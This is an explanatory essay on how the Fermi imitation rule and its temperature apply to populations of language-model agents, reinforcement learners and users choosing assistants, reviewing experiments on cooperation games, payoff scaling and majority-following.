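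The difference arises because the strategies react to one another. A typical collective strategy written by Claude Haiku 4.5 contributes with a probability of 25% if fewer than a tenth of its opponents contributed in the previous round, and 70% if between a quarter and a half did. Suppose a player has three partners using this strategy and nobody is contributing. If the player contributes, it loses half a unit, but one in three of each partner's opponents has now contributed, so each partner's chance of contributing in the next round rises by 45 percentage points. Each partner's contribution is worth half a unit to the player, so the expected gain is 3 × 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.68 units, which is more than the half unit the player lost.

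In a group of 64, one contributor makes up less than 2% of anyone's opponents. The same strategy does not react at all, and the player loses 0.97 units. This explanation also fits a check by Willis and colleagues, who had each assistant play 16 games per generation instead of four. The extra games average out much of the luck in who meets whom, but the results hardly changed.

### How strong β = 1 is

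Willis and colleagues describe β = 1 as moderate selection. Since their payoffs run from 0 to 1, the probability of copying always lies between 27% and 73%. In a public goods group of 64, an assistant that always keeps its unit earns one unit more per round than one that always contributes. After rescaling, this difference is 0.34, and the contributor's user copies the free-rider's set-up 58% of the time. Each comparison therefore favours the free-rider only slightly, but the bias adds up over 2,000 generations.

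Even strong selection would not eliminate collective users entirely, because exploration keeps bringing them back. The balance is easy to estimate. If collective users make up a share x and earn Δ less than the others, the share stops changing when

x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2) = 0.0025(1 − 2x)

The left side is the loss through copying and the right side is the net gain from random changes of instruction. For the public goods game in groups of 64, a Δ of 0.04 gives the observed 11% share of collective users at β = 1. The same Δ predicts 29% at β = 0.25 and 3% at β = 4, not far from the simulated 23% and 4%. So random changes probably account for most of the remaining collective users, who should not be read as a stable cooperative minority. GPT-5.4 Mini with a collective instruction accounts for 8 of the 11 percentage points, and a single random change can produce it from the most common set-up,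 GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction.

In the common-pool game with groups of four, the instruction can be a poor predictor of behaviour. As β rises from 1 to 4, the share of users with a collective instruction falls from 56% to 12%, but welfare rises slightly. The users have switched to Gemini with a selfish instruction, which reaches a share of 87%, and Gemini's selfish strategies manage the stock well in small groups.

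### What gets lost when users copy a label

A user who switches copies only a label, the model and the instruction, and the strategies behind each label vary a great deal. Willis and colleagues recorded how each strategy responds to every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a seven-round game for four players, 5,461 situations in all. In the public goods game, two collective strategies from the same model differed on average by 1.3 times as much as two lists of response probabilities drawn at random. (This is possible because real strategies tend towards definite answers, which lie further apart than random percentages.)

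The labels are least informative in the common-pool game. The distance between the average collective and the average selfish strategy was only 0.7 times the typical spread within a set for Claude, and 0.6 times for Gemini. When the instruction used the word "collective", all three models wrote strategies that were closer to their selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A user who hears that a friend is happy with a collective Gemini assistant therefore learns little about how their own would behave.

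An unusually good strategy therefore cannot spread, although its owner is slightly more likely to keep it. Instead, the type with the best average spreads, and a user who copies a very successful peer will usually do worse than that peer did. The population can learn which model and instruction to choose, but it cannot improve the strategies themselves.

### Selection among five models

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) treats the model itself as the strategy, so a copy is exact. It uses a different collective-risk game, in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units in total, so an equal share is 20 per player. If the pool misses the target, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p, the risk.

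The researchers took one model from each of five developers (Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) and had them play against copies of themselves and in every pairing, with between one and five seats for each model. They then put the measured payoffs into a Fermi calculation with β = 1. In this calculation, new models enter so rarely that at most two compete at a time, and the result is the share of time that each model makes up the whole population. The copying happens only in the calculation, since no agent copied another or saw which model did best.

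At moderate and high risk, the model that selection favoured depended on population size. With six agents, all playing at the same table, it was Qwen3-235B, the lowest contributor relative to its tablemates. With 30 agents in randomly drawn groups, it was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The switch came at seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen3-235B at both population sizes.

Gemini contributes 2 units in almost every round. Qwen usually does the same for nine rounds and then contributes nothing in the last. Suppose that five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent play this way when the risk is 90%. The pool ends at 118, two units short, so each agent has only a 10% chance of keeping its remaining units. The expected payoff is 2.0 for each Gemini agent, which has 20 units left, and 2.2 for the Qwen agent, which has 22. If these six agents are the whole population, there are no other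 payoffs to compare. A Gemini agent that compares its payoff with the Qwen agent's has a 55% chance of copying it, even though Qwen's missing contribution lowered every agent's expected payoff, including its own.

When the same Qwen agent plays among 29 Gemini agents, each Gemini agent is in its group only 5 times in 29 and otherwise keeps 20 units, for an average of 16.9. The Qwen agent still gets 2.2, so a Gemini agent's chance of copying it falls below one in two million.

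Huynh and colleagues found that selection in the six-agent population also hurt the group. At a risk of 90%, the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. The winners stayed the same under stronger selection but changed under weak selection or when the researchers removed one of the candidates. The sensitivity to weak selection matters because β = 1 is much stronger here than in Willis and colleagues' assistant simulation. Here, a payoff gap of 15 units makes copying almost certain, whereas no gap in that simulation could raise the probability of copying above 73%.

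The models' behaviour gives some support to the idea of selection among fixed types. Four of the five contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five kept contributing when there was no risk and nothing to gain. Models that adjust so little to the stakes would have to be replaced before the population's behaviour changed much. The experiment does not show that operators would choose the replacements by comparing payoffs.

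### When a formula does the imitating for the agents

A society of language-model agents can look as if it is imitating when a formula makes every decision about copying. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, simulated eight agents, all running on Llama 3 70B, who met in two groups of four and split their restaurant bills. An agent that orders the expensive meal passes most of the extra cost on to the others. Each agent's prompt contained one of four strategies:

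- The easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and punishes nobody.
- The cooperator-punisher also orders the cheap meal, but punishes those who don't.
- The moralist does the same and also punishes agents who fail to punish.
- The reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, and then cooperates for good.

The language model chose the meals, always following its assigned strategy, and decided whom to punish. After each meal, the program compared each agent with a random other agent from either group and applied the Fermi rule with β = 1. The paper's introduction describes agents who reflect, compare themselves with others and change their strategies, but the Fermi rule determined whether they switched. Strategies were copied exactly, as in the ordinary Fermi rule in a well-mixed population, and the language model affected the copying only through the payoffs.

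When Warnakulasuriya and colleagues left the costs of punishment to the language model, reluctant cooperators took over. When punishing cost 1 and being punished cost 3 or 6, reluctant cooperators disappeared. The researchers think this agrees with Boyd and Richerson's mathematical model of punishment, from which they took the strategies. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the evidence is thin because there was only one run of ten meals for each of the six combinations of starting mix and punishment setting.

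Chance seems to determine the outcome between moralists and cooperator-punishers. In one starting mix, the moralists took over at a penalty of 6 and coexisted with the punishers at 3. In the other mix, these results were reversed. Once nobody defects, both strategies earn the same, so every comparison between them is decided at random, and in a group of eight agents a few such comparisons can determine the outcome.

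De Curtò and de Zarzà, in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, use the Fermi curve for a different purpose. Their 40 agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 on a network, and each has a propensity to cooperate, σ, between 0 and 1. After every round, the program calculates

new σ = (1 − γ)σ + γ(0.40 S + 0.35 R + 0.25 L)

Here γ is the agent's learning rate, about 0.15 on average. S is the part that comes from neighbours, R depends on the agent's own payoff, and L is advice from a language model. The Fermi curve appears only in S:

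S = F × (neighbours' average σ) + (1 − F) × σ, with F = 1/(1 + exp[−2(neighbours' average payoff − own payoff)])

In this model, F sets how far an agent moves towards the average strategy of all its neighbours, including those with the lowest payoffs, whereas under the ordinary rule it would be the probability of copying one neighbour's strategy exactly. Suppose an agent has σ = 0.6 and its neighbours average 0.4 with much higher payoffs. A Fermi imitator that picked a neighbour with σ = 0.4 would almost certainly switch to 0.4. In this model, the social part lowers the agent's σ by 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.012, to 0.588.

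In de Curtò and de Zarzà's simulations, cooperation was about 60% at the end of a run on a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few are long. Little of that cooperation came from imitation. With pure Fermi imitation, cooperation fell to 11%, well below the 49% among agents that chose at random. Changing the Fermi curve's selection intensity from 0.5 to 4 moved final cooperation by less than one percentage point, while giving the language model's advice more weight raised it from 49% to 83%.

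The payoff term R also favours cooperation independently of copying success. It pulls σ upwards whenever an agent earns more than 2 per neighbour, whether the agent cooperated or defected. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns 5 per neighbour, and R then pulls it towards a propensity of 0.92. So the model makes a successful exploiter more cooperative, which is the opposite of what payoff-based imitation does.

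### Agents that write their own next strategy

The shared-resource game in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* comes closer to letting agents choose. Ten villagers fish from one lake. In the rule-based version, a villager meets another at random and adopts that villager's fishing effort, readiness to monitor others and belief about a fair catch, all with the Fermi probability.

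In the language-model version, a prompt replaces the formula. The prompt tells agents that they observe every villager's effort and total payoff, and asks them to update their personal strategies and propose policies for the community to vote on. An agent can imitate a successful villager's effort but cannot see the written strategy behind it, and the prompt does not instruct it to copy anyone.

When the researchers removed both social learning and voting, the villages lasted an average of 16.2 rounds before the fish ran out or someone starved. They lasted 17.6 rounds with social learning alone and 27.1 with voting alone. The paper suggests that agents may have imitated villagers who were doing well in the short term by overfishing. That would fit the Fermi rule, but the researchers did not test whether agents' strategies moved towards those of villagers with higher payoffs. Agents who ignored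 payoffs could have produced similar survival times.

In a rich environment, rule-based villages did best when they started with a mixture of altruistic and selfish members, because members could copy whatever worked. Language-model villages did not consistently benefit from a mixed start. The paper's explanation is that without explicit copying, their agents stayed closer to the norm they started with. If so, a Fermi model would overstate how quickly these agents make use of the different strategies around them.

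Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, fixed whom agents learned from but let them write their own strategies. The agents played a repeated donation game for ten generations. After each generation, the higher-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Survival depended only on rank, so an agent just below the middle was removed however small the gap, much as in the zero-temperature limit of the Fermi rule. Unlike a Fermi agent, a new agent learned from the best half of the population and did not have to copy any strategy exactly.

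Cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only weakly with Gemini 1.5 Flash and collapsed with GPT-4o. The selection rule was the same each time, so the models must have differed in how they played or in how they rewrote the advice they received. If a model tends to make advice slightly more generous each time it passes it on, cooperation will rise even if payoffs play no part. These models are now old, but the same problem applies to newer ones.

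According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out biased rewriting as an explanation for their results. Pilgrim and colleagues' own market experiment therefore includes a neutral condition, in which prompts are rewritten between generations without selection. Any trend that also appears in that condition comes from the rewriting. Studies that fit a Fermi curve to evolving prompts need the same control, because biased rewriting can look like selection.

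In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026), fifty GPT-4o agents on networks played the repeated prisoner's dilemma using strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. The strategies evolved over 100 generations by "replication and mutation". That phrase could describe the Fermi rule, death-birth updating or survival of the top half, and on a network the choice between them can reverse the result.

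Cooperation persisted on every network and was highest on scale-free ones, but it varied widely where all agents were linked to each other or to one central agent. De Curtò and de Zarzà found the opposite order in their model, with 46% cooperation on a scale-free network and 60% on the small-world one. Hubs might help or harm cooperation because they make the number of neighbours unequal, but the two studies' update rules differ too much for their results to explain the effect.

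The results also differed by prompt language. Populations with Hindi prompts drifted towards defection, and those with French prompts were the most volatile. The game was the same in all three languages, so the Fermi rule does not obviously explain these differences. They more likely come from how GPT-4o reads and rewrites prompts in each language, or from chance.

Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which evolving prompts collapsed into defection under selection between individuals but stayed prosocial under selection between groups. In both cases, as in the work of Vallinder and Hughes, the experimenters set the rules for which strategies survive.

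### Would real users switch like this?

The Fermi rule describes users choosing an assistant better than it describes the agents themselves. Someone curious about another assistant may well ask one acquaintance at a time. They learn roughly how satisfied that person is, but do not see the assistant's code or reasoning. They then either switch completely or stay. Mistaken impressions and passing moods add noise to the decision. If the assistants compete for a shared resource, the user sees the benefit of an aggressive one but not the harm it does to strangers. This situation drives welfare down in the simulation by Willis and colleagues.

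The obvious weakness is what happens when both people are equally satisfied. The Fermi rule then has the user switch half the time, at any temperature. Real users have to move their files, learn new habits and perhaps pay for a second subscription. One can add a switching cost s, measured in the same units as the payoffs:

P(switch) = 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − other's payoff + s)/K])

With K = 0.1 and s = 0.3, an equally satisfied user switches 5% of the time instead of 50%. This makes the model more realistic without changing which assistant spreads in a large, well-mixed population, because s applies in both directions and more users still move towards the assistant with the higher payoff than away from it. However, all switching slows down, which gives random changes more influence on the final mix.

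Brand loyalty is more damaging because it works in one direction. Suppose that only users of assistant A have the extra reluctance s to switch. Users move from A to B with probability 1/(1 + exp[(π_A − π_B + s)/K]) and from B to A with probability 1/(1 + exp[(π_B − π_A)/K]), where π_A and π_B are the payoffs. The second probability is larger whenever π_A > π_B − s/2, so A gains users even if its payoff is lower than B's, as long as the difference is less than s/2. A researcher who fitted the plain Fermi rule to such a market would wrongly conclude that A had the higher payoff.

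Willis and colleagues left out both a general switching cost and loyalty to particular models. They present their results as an indication of where imitation pushes a population and make no claim about how fast a real one would get there. Omitting the general switching cost does little harm for that purpose, but loyalty to particular models could change which strategy wins.

Copying a prompt may also fail to reproduce the behavior that made it successful. Huynh and colleagues reworded the instructions of their game without changing its rules. Under one rewording, Grok 4.20's average contribution fell from 35 units to 21, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's stayed at 20. A prompt that worked well for one user may therefore produce different behavior when another user rewords it, or runs even the exact text on a different model.

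None of these studies followed real users as they changed assistants, or agents that passed prompts to each other of their own accord. People publish prompts and "skills", which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. But a download count shows only that someone took a copy, often from a public collection and not from anyone they know. To estimate a Fermi curve, a researcher would need to know how satisfied the person who switched and the person they copied were before the switch. The researcher would also need data on the many comparisons that did not lead to a switch.

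An experiment could test whether people copy each other's choice of assistant because of payoffs. Researchers could randomly assign users to see either how satisfied an acquaintance is with another assistant or only which assistant the acquaintance has. If switching followed the satisfaction gap much more closely in the first group, that would be direct evidence that payoffs drive the copying. Grujić and Lenaerts made the same comparison for single moves in a prisoner's dilemma by hiding the neighbours' earnings.

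## What the temperature would measure in learning agents and language models

Fitting a Fermi curve to the switching behaviour of AI agents gives a value for K even if the agents copy nobody. A researcher cannot tell from the curve alone whether the randomness in the agents' choices comes from misjudged payoffs, deliberate risks or something else. But with computer agents, the researcher can change one source at a time and see whether K changes.

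### Sampling temperature

The obvious candidate in a language model is its sampling temperature, T. The model gives every possible next word a score and draws one at random, with a probability proportional to exp(score/T). If an agent has to answer with either "stay" or "copy", then

P(copy) = 1/(1 + exp[(score of "stay" − score of "copy")/T])

A language model's sampling rule has the same form as the Fermi rule, but uses scores instead of payoffs. If the score for "copy" minus the score for "stay" always equalled a constant a times the neighbour's payoff advantage, K would be T/a, and halving the sampling temperature T would halve K. But the scores come from training on text, and they may not rise in proportion to payoffs.

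In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) varied the sampling temperature in a related task. Their agents saw a list of other agents' opinions and chose between two meaningless labels. The choices depended on the size of the majority in much the same way at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. If sampling caused the randomness in these choices, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 should have made the agents five times as sensitive to the size of the majority, so that an answer with a 73% chance at 1.0 would have had a 99% chance at 0.2.

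The randomness may have come from the prompts instead. Each prompt listed the agents under random names, and the researchers randomly swapped the labels of the two opinions. A model could therefore give almost the same answer every time to any one prompt and still seem to choose at random across many prompts. This would also explain why Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues saw little effect when they gave their agents different sampling temperatures. To check, a researcher could submit one prompt many times, then many versions of it that differ only in irrelevant details. If only the second set produces varied answers, K measures sensitivity to wording.

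### Misjudged payoffs and random choices

Errors in judging payoffs can produce the Fermi curve exactly. Suppose an agent always copies a neighbour it believes has a higher payoff, but its estimate of the difference includes a random error. If the error follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, the Fermi formula gives the probability of copying, and K is the scale of the error. A normally distributed error gives nearly the same curve, with K about 0.6 times the error's standard deviation.

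Such errors arise when agents judge each other by only a few games. In *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) studied populations in which the number of games varies at random, so two individuals with the same strategy can earn different amounts. This random variation in payoffs has the same effect as a higher temperature.

If K comes from this source, it should shrink as agents see more games. Suppose the payoff from a single game has a standard deviation of 2 points, and an agent compares its own average with a neighbour's. K is about 0.9 if each average covers four games and about 0.45 if each covers 16. A willingness to take risks, by contrast, would not depend on the number of games.

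Luck of this kind could have little effect in the assistant simulation by Willis and colleagues. They set K to 1 on a scale where no payoff gap can exceed 1, and the luck in four games adds at most about 2% to K. In the lattice experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the prompts stated the neighbours' payoffs exactly, so agents could err only by misreading them.

Exploration is a separate source of randomness, but it can easily raise a fitted K. Suppose agents copy with a true K of 0.1 but make a fifth of their decisions by coin flip. An agent that is 1 point ahead of its neighbour should almost never switch, but the coin flips make it switch 10% of the time. A researcher who fits the Fermi rule to these decisions without an exploration term would get a K of about 0.46. Agents that are 3 points ahead also switch 10% of the time, which would give a K of about 1.4. A fitted K that grows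 with the size of the payoff gaps in the data is therefore a sign of exploration.

### The exploration setting of a reinforcement learner

A reinforcement learner changes its behaviour in response to its own rewards. In the simplest form of Q-learning, it keeps an estimate Q of what each action earns. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, it updates the estimate for that action:

new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q)

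The learning rate α determines how much the latest reward counts. Fuller versions keep separate estimates for different situations and include expected future rewards.

The learner also needs a way to choose between actions. Under the softmax rule, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the exploration temperature. With two actions, this gives

P(cooperate) = 1/(1 + exp[(Q of defecting − Q of cooperating)/τ])

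In a donation game with a cost of 1, defecting against one partner yields a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the partner does. A learner that estimates both payoffs correctly therefore cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e) at τ = 1, or about 27% of the time. In a well-mixed population of Fermi copiers playing the same game, cooperation falls to zero at every K.

| Temperature (τ or K) | Long-run cooperation, softmax learners | Long-run cooperation, Fermi copiers | Time for copiers to fall from 50% to 1% |
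|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.7 |
| 1 | 27% | 0% | 9.9 |
| 5 | 45% | 0% | 46 |

The last column counts one unit of time as one chance to revise per agent, on average.

The results differ because the learner can choose cooperation even in a population of defectors, and at τ = 1 it does so in 27% of rounds. A copier can take up cooperation only from a cooperator. Each comparison favours defection on average, so the number of cooperators falls, and once it reaches zero, cooperation cannot return.

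Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, analysed a similar learner that follows the logit rule. When two such players with β = 1 play a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the paper's formula gives that both cooperate 7% of the time, both defect 53% of the time and only one cooperates 39% of the time. Each player again cooperates 27% of the time.

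Fitting the Fermi rule to softmax learners could produce a convincing but false result. In a large, well-mixed population playing this game, a cooperator earns 1 less than a defector. A settled learner at τ = 1 that has just cooperated defects next time with probability 73%, and one that has just defected cooperates with probability 27%. A Fermi agent at K = 1 would copy someone of the other type with the same probabilities. A researcher who examined only agents paired with someone who had acted differently would therefore find that the Fermi rule fit exactly, with K equal to τ, although nobody had copied anyone. But the learners would switch just as often when paired with someone who had acted the same way.

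Many Q-learners instead use the epsilon-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the higher Q. In the donation game, such a learner cooperates with probability ε/2, whether the payoff from defecting is higher by 1 or by 100. The setting ε therefore resembles K less closely, and corresponds to the exploration rate μ that modellers add to the Fermi rule.

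### The cooperation ceiling and the proposed escape

*The Cooperation Ceiling* turns this difference between copying others and learning from one's own payoffs into a general classification. Foster and colleagues call an update rule *purely extrinsic* if it meets three conditions:

1. An agent's chance of changing its action depends only on payoffs in the population's current state.
2. That chance never falls when agents already using the new action earn more, and it rises with the payoff of at least one of them. It never rises when anyone else earns more.
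3. The rule has no built-in preference for either action.

The Fermi rule meets all three. It is also *neutrally monotone*, as the theorem requires. This means that when everyone earns the same, the size of that payoff does not matter, and starting with more cooperators cannot lead to fewer at the next step.

In a two-action game, every such rule has the same ceiling of one half as the Fermi rule, under the same conditions: the population is well mixed, every defector earns more than every cooperator whenever both are present, and exploration favours neither action. Members of the population may have different payoffs.

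The proof compares the population with one in which everyone earns the same. Equalising the payoffs can only help cooperators, because they had been earning less. With equal payoffs, cooperation and defection differ only in name, so each must average exactly one half. Cooperation in the original population therefore cannot average more than one half.

The proposed solution is to use *purely intrinsic* rules, under which an agent's chance of switching strategies depends on its own payoff but not on other agents' payoffs. Foster and colleagues study two such rules, introspection and aspiration. Under introspection, an agent compares its payoff with what it would earn by switching, as in Couto and colleagues' model. Under aspiration, an agent is more likely to switch the further its payoff falls below a target.

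They tested these rules in a public goods game in which the whole population of N players shares one pot, which is multiplied by a factor r. None of their 28,000 parameter combinations for the Fermi rule produced more than 50% cooperation. Cooperation exceeded 50% under both intrinsic rules in 90% of combinations with r greater than N, but in none with r less than N.

This makes the escape much narrower than it sounds, because when r is greater than N, each player gets back more than it contributes, so even a selfish player does better by contributing. In the earlier two-player game, where each can put 1 into a pot that triples, an introspective player at β = 1 contributes 62% of the time when there is no other exploration. If the pot grows by only half, so that free-riding earns more, the player contributes 44% of the time. Learning from one's own payoffs keeps a player from abandoning a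 profitable action just because a free-rider earns more, as can happen under the Fermi rule, but it does not solve a real social dilemma.

Foster and colleagues mixed introspective players with players following the Moran process, in which successful behaviour replaces that of random individuals. When r was greater than N, enough introspective players could lift cooperation above one half. More were needed if selection among the Moran players was stronger or if the introspective players were less sensitive to payoffs. When r was less than N, adding introspective players reduced cooperation.

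If AI agents in a well-mixed population facing such a dilemma exceed the ceiling by cooperating more than half the time in the long run, something other than unbiased Fermi copying must be influencing their choices. In language models, the most likely reason is a preference for cooperation from training or instructions. The third condition assumes that agents have no such preference.

### Reinforcement learners on lattices

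On a lattice, copiers can cooperate more than learners. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) compares several kinds of agent in a public goods game that multiplies the pot by 4.4. Every run began with cooperators in one half of the lattice and defectors in the other. Agents that copied others under the Fermi rule settled at about 76% cooperation. Q-learners reached a mixture of cooperation and defection. Agents trained with MAPPO, a method that adjusts neural networks to increase their expected reward, ended up defecting.

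If the groups had five members, as is usual on a square lattice, a contributor got back only 0.88 of each unit it put into a pot. An agent that learns the consequences of its own actions well should therefore stop contributing. A copier instead imitates the high earners inside clusters of cooperators, so those clusters can survive.

However, the final pattern does not always show which kind of agent produced it. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) studied Q-learners that could move on lattices with empty sites. They found that games with fixed update rules can be qualitatively equivalent to games in which agents learn.

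Learners can also respond to one another without imitation. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026), agents on a square lattice play the weak prisoner's dilemma, and each agent's reward combines its payoff with its reputation. Other agents therefore affect a learner's reward, but it still learns from its own experience. The paper uses β for the weight of reputation in the reward, not for selection intensity.

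### Ten payoff scales

If K is a fixed property of an agent, multiplying all payoffs by ten should make its choices much less random. But if an agent judges payoffs only relative to one another, its K grows in proportion to them and its behaviour stays the same.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether language models behave the same when all payoffs are multiplied by the same factor. In each game, two copies of one model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, framed as a criminal interrogation. The payoffs were penalties: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and, when only one defected, 10 for the cooperator and 0 for the defector. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. They used five commercial models, prompts in five languages,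 and instructions telling each agent that it was cooperative or selfish. The models played 10,000 games in total.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Pattern as penalties grow |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% and 45% | Dips below a factor of 1, then recovers |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% and 68% | Rises, then levels off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% and 87% | Stays high |
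| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% and 49% | Falls slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% and 91% | Shifts from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating |

All five models changed their behaviour more than chance would explain. The changes were largest at the small end of the scale, and factors above 1 had no consistent effect. The response curves were negatively correlated in six of the ten pairs of models, so the average across models varied less than three of the five models did individually.

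Neither account of K fits these results. If K grew with the payoffs, each model's cooperation would have stayed constant. A fixed K cannot easily explain why Grok's cooperation went from 27% to 91%. In a single choice, changing the scale of the payoffs at a fixed K can move cooperation towards or away from 50% but never across it. At a factor of 0.01, defecting reduces the penalty in a round by only 0.02 or 0.04, so an agent with a K of 1 would choose almost at random. An agent with a smaller K might already prefer to defect, but larger penalties would then strengthen that preference. Repeated play and averaging over different prompts make real data less tidy, but they would not easily produce so large a reversal.

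Han and colleagues also ran the Fermi rule on the same payoffs, with populations of 100 copying one another's strategies for the ten-round game. The four strategies were always cooperating, always defecting and two that respond to the previous round. At the smallest payoffs, all four were about equally common. As payoffs grew, always defecting took over almost completely. Its share was higher at the largest payoffs than at the smallest in all 80 parameter settings they tried.

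The language models moved the other way overall, mainly because of GPT and Grok. At factors of 0.25 and above, between 26% and 31% of the agents' records most resembled unconditional defection, compared with 45% to 100% of the simulated population. This is not a direct test of imitation, because the language models played in fixed pairs and none could copy a successful agent from another game. The experiment shows how unchanging models respond to different numbers, not how strategies replace one another as they do in the simulation.

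The results still matter for fitting K to language models, because the fitted value may depend on how the prompt writes the payoffs. Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle fractions differently because fractions are rarer in text. They also point out that the story and the personality instructions stay the same as the penalties grow. Unexpectedly, all five models cooperated more at the two smallest scales when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Before using a fitted K to predict behaviour in another game, a researcher should at least measure it again with the same payoffs in different units.

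### Following a majority

A Fermi-like curve can also describe agents that respond to numbers of people instead of payoffs. In the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, an agent saw which of two opinions every other agent held and then chose one. Let m be the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

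P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1] = 1/(1 + exp[−2βm])

The second form is the Fermi curve, with the majority's lead in place of a payoff gap. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, and 1/(2β) acts as a temperature.

Below β = 1, a group cannot form a lasting majority. Suppose 60% of agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.2. An agent then chooses that opinion 55% of the time at β = 0.5, so the majority shrinks, and 69% of the time at β = 2, so it grows. Full agreement requires a higher β, roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 2 for 50 agents. In tests of models that are now old, groups of that size reached full agreement in all 20 runs with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, but never with Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

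The experiment had no payoffs, so the agents were conforming, not copying those with higher payoffs. Conformity and payoff copying can push a population in opposite directions. Suppose 80% of agents cooperate in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, where defectors always earn more. Under the Fermi rule, cooperation falls. If agents instead follow the majority with β = 2, each cooperates 92% of the time and cooperation rises. If 80% of agents defect at the start, defection rises under both rules, so it is hard to distinguish them in an experiment that begins with mostly defectors.

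Fermi agents and conformists also differ when both options have the same payoff. A Fermi agent looks at one other agent, and the probability that this agent holds the more common option equals that option's share. A 60% majority therefore stays at 60% on average and changes only by chance. Conformists look at the whole group, so they turn a small lead into a large one if the majority force is strong enough.

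Misjudgement can also affect measurements of conformity. De Marzo and colleagues found that for most models the majority force weakened as groups grew. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with newer models and found no weakening for Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. The force did weaken for GPT-4o, but this effect disappeared when Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to the prompt.

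Itkin's conclusion that the model failed to extract a count from a long list is probably only part of the explanation. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its accuracy did not decline with the length of the list, and De Marzo and colleagues found no major decline in counting tests either. GPT-4o seems able to judge the majority, but less reliably when asked which opinion to support. Whatever the cause, the apparent temperature depended on how the prompt presented the information, and one extra sentence could change it.

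On networks, agents see only their neighbours, so following the majority may not lead the whole group to agree. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), language models chose colours, and a regression tested whether they followed their neighbours' previous choices. ChatGPT followed the majority well in one network, but the whole group agreed in only 18 of 30 games. Groups of Mistral Large agents often got stuck with most agents matching the majority of their neighbours. This looks much like the clusters that form under payoff copying, although no agent compared earnings.

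A single temperature is even less likely to describe a population of different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games, in which agents try to settle on a shared label. Models tended to repeat the label most common in their memory, and larger models did so more strongly. The stronger model's label spread through the population. A researcher who fitted one majority force to all the models would miss this difference, which determined whose label won.

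### When agents can copy K

So far, K has been a fixed setting or a by-product of how agents work. Selection could also change K if agents with some values of it do better than others. The outcome then depends on whether agents learn from their own payoffs or copy their neighbours.

*Evolution of noisy learning in games* models how selection intensity β evolves over generations in agents that learn from their own payoffs. Players meet in pairs, and those who earn more have more offspring, who inherit their β. In most prisoner's dilemmas, the learner with the higher β is less noisy, defects more often and earns more, so β rises without limit and average payoffs fall.

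In many snowdrift games, β stops at a finite value because some noise gives a player an advantage. In one example, a player earns 0.1 by cooperating alone and 1.5 by defecting alone. When a noisy player with β = 2 is cooperating alone and reconsiders, it has a 45% chance of switching to defection, because it would lose only 0.1. If it switches, both players are defecting, and the other player, with β = 16, tends to switch to cooperation. The noisy player is then defecting alone and has only a 27% chance of switching back when it reconsiders, so it spends more time in the position it prefers.

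Copying on a lattice has a different effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, gave each agent its own K and let agents copy both strategies and values of K. An agent compares payoffs with one neighbour and uses its own K to calculate the Fermi probability. The program makes two separate random draws with that probability, one for copying the neighbour's strategy and one for copying the neighbour's K. For example, an agent with K = 0.3 whose neighbour earns 0.9 more has a 95% chance of copying each, and a 91% chance of copying both.

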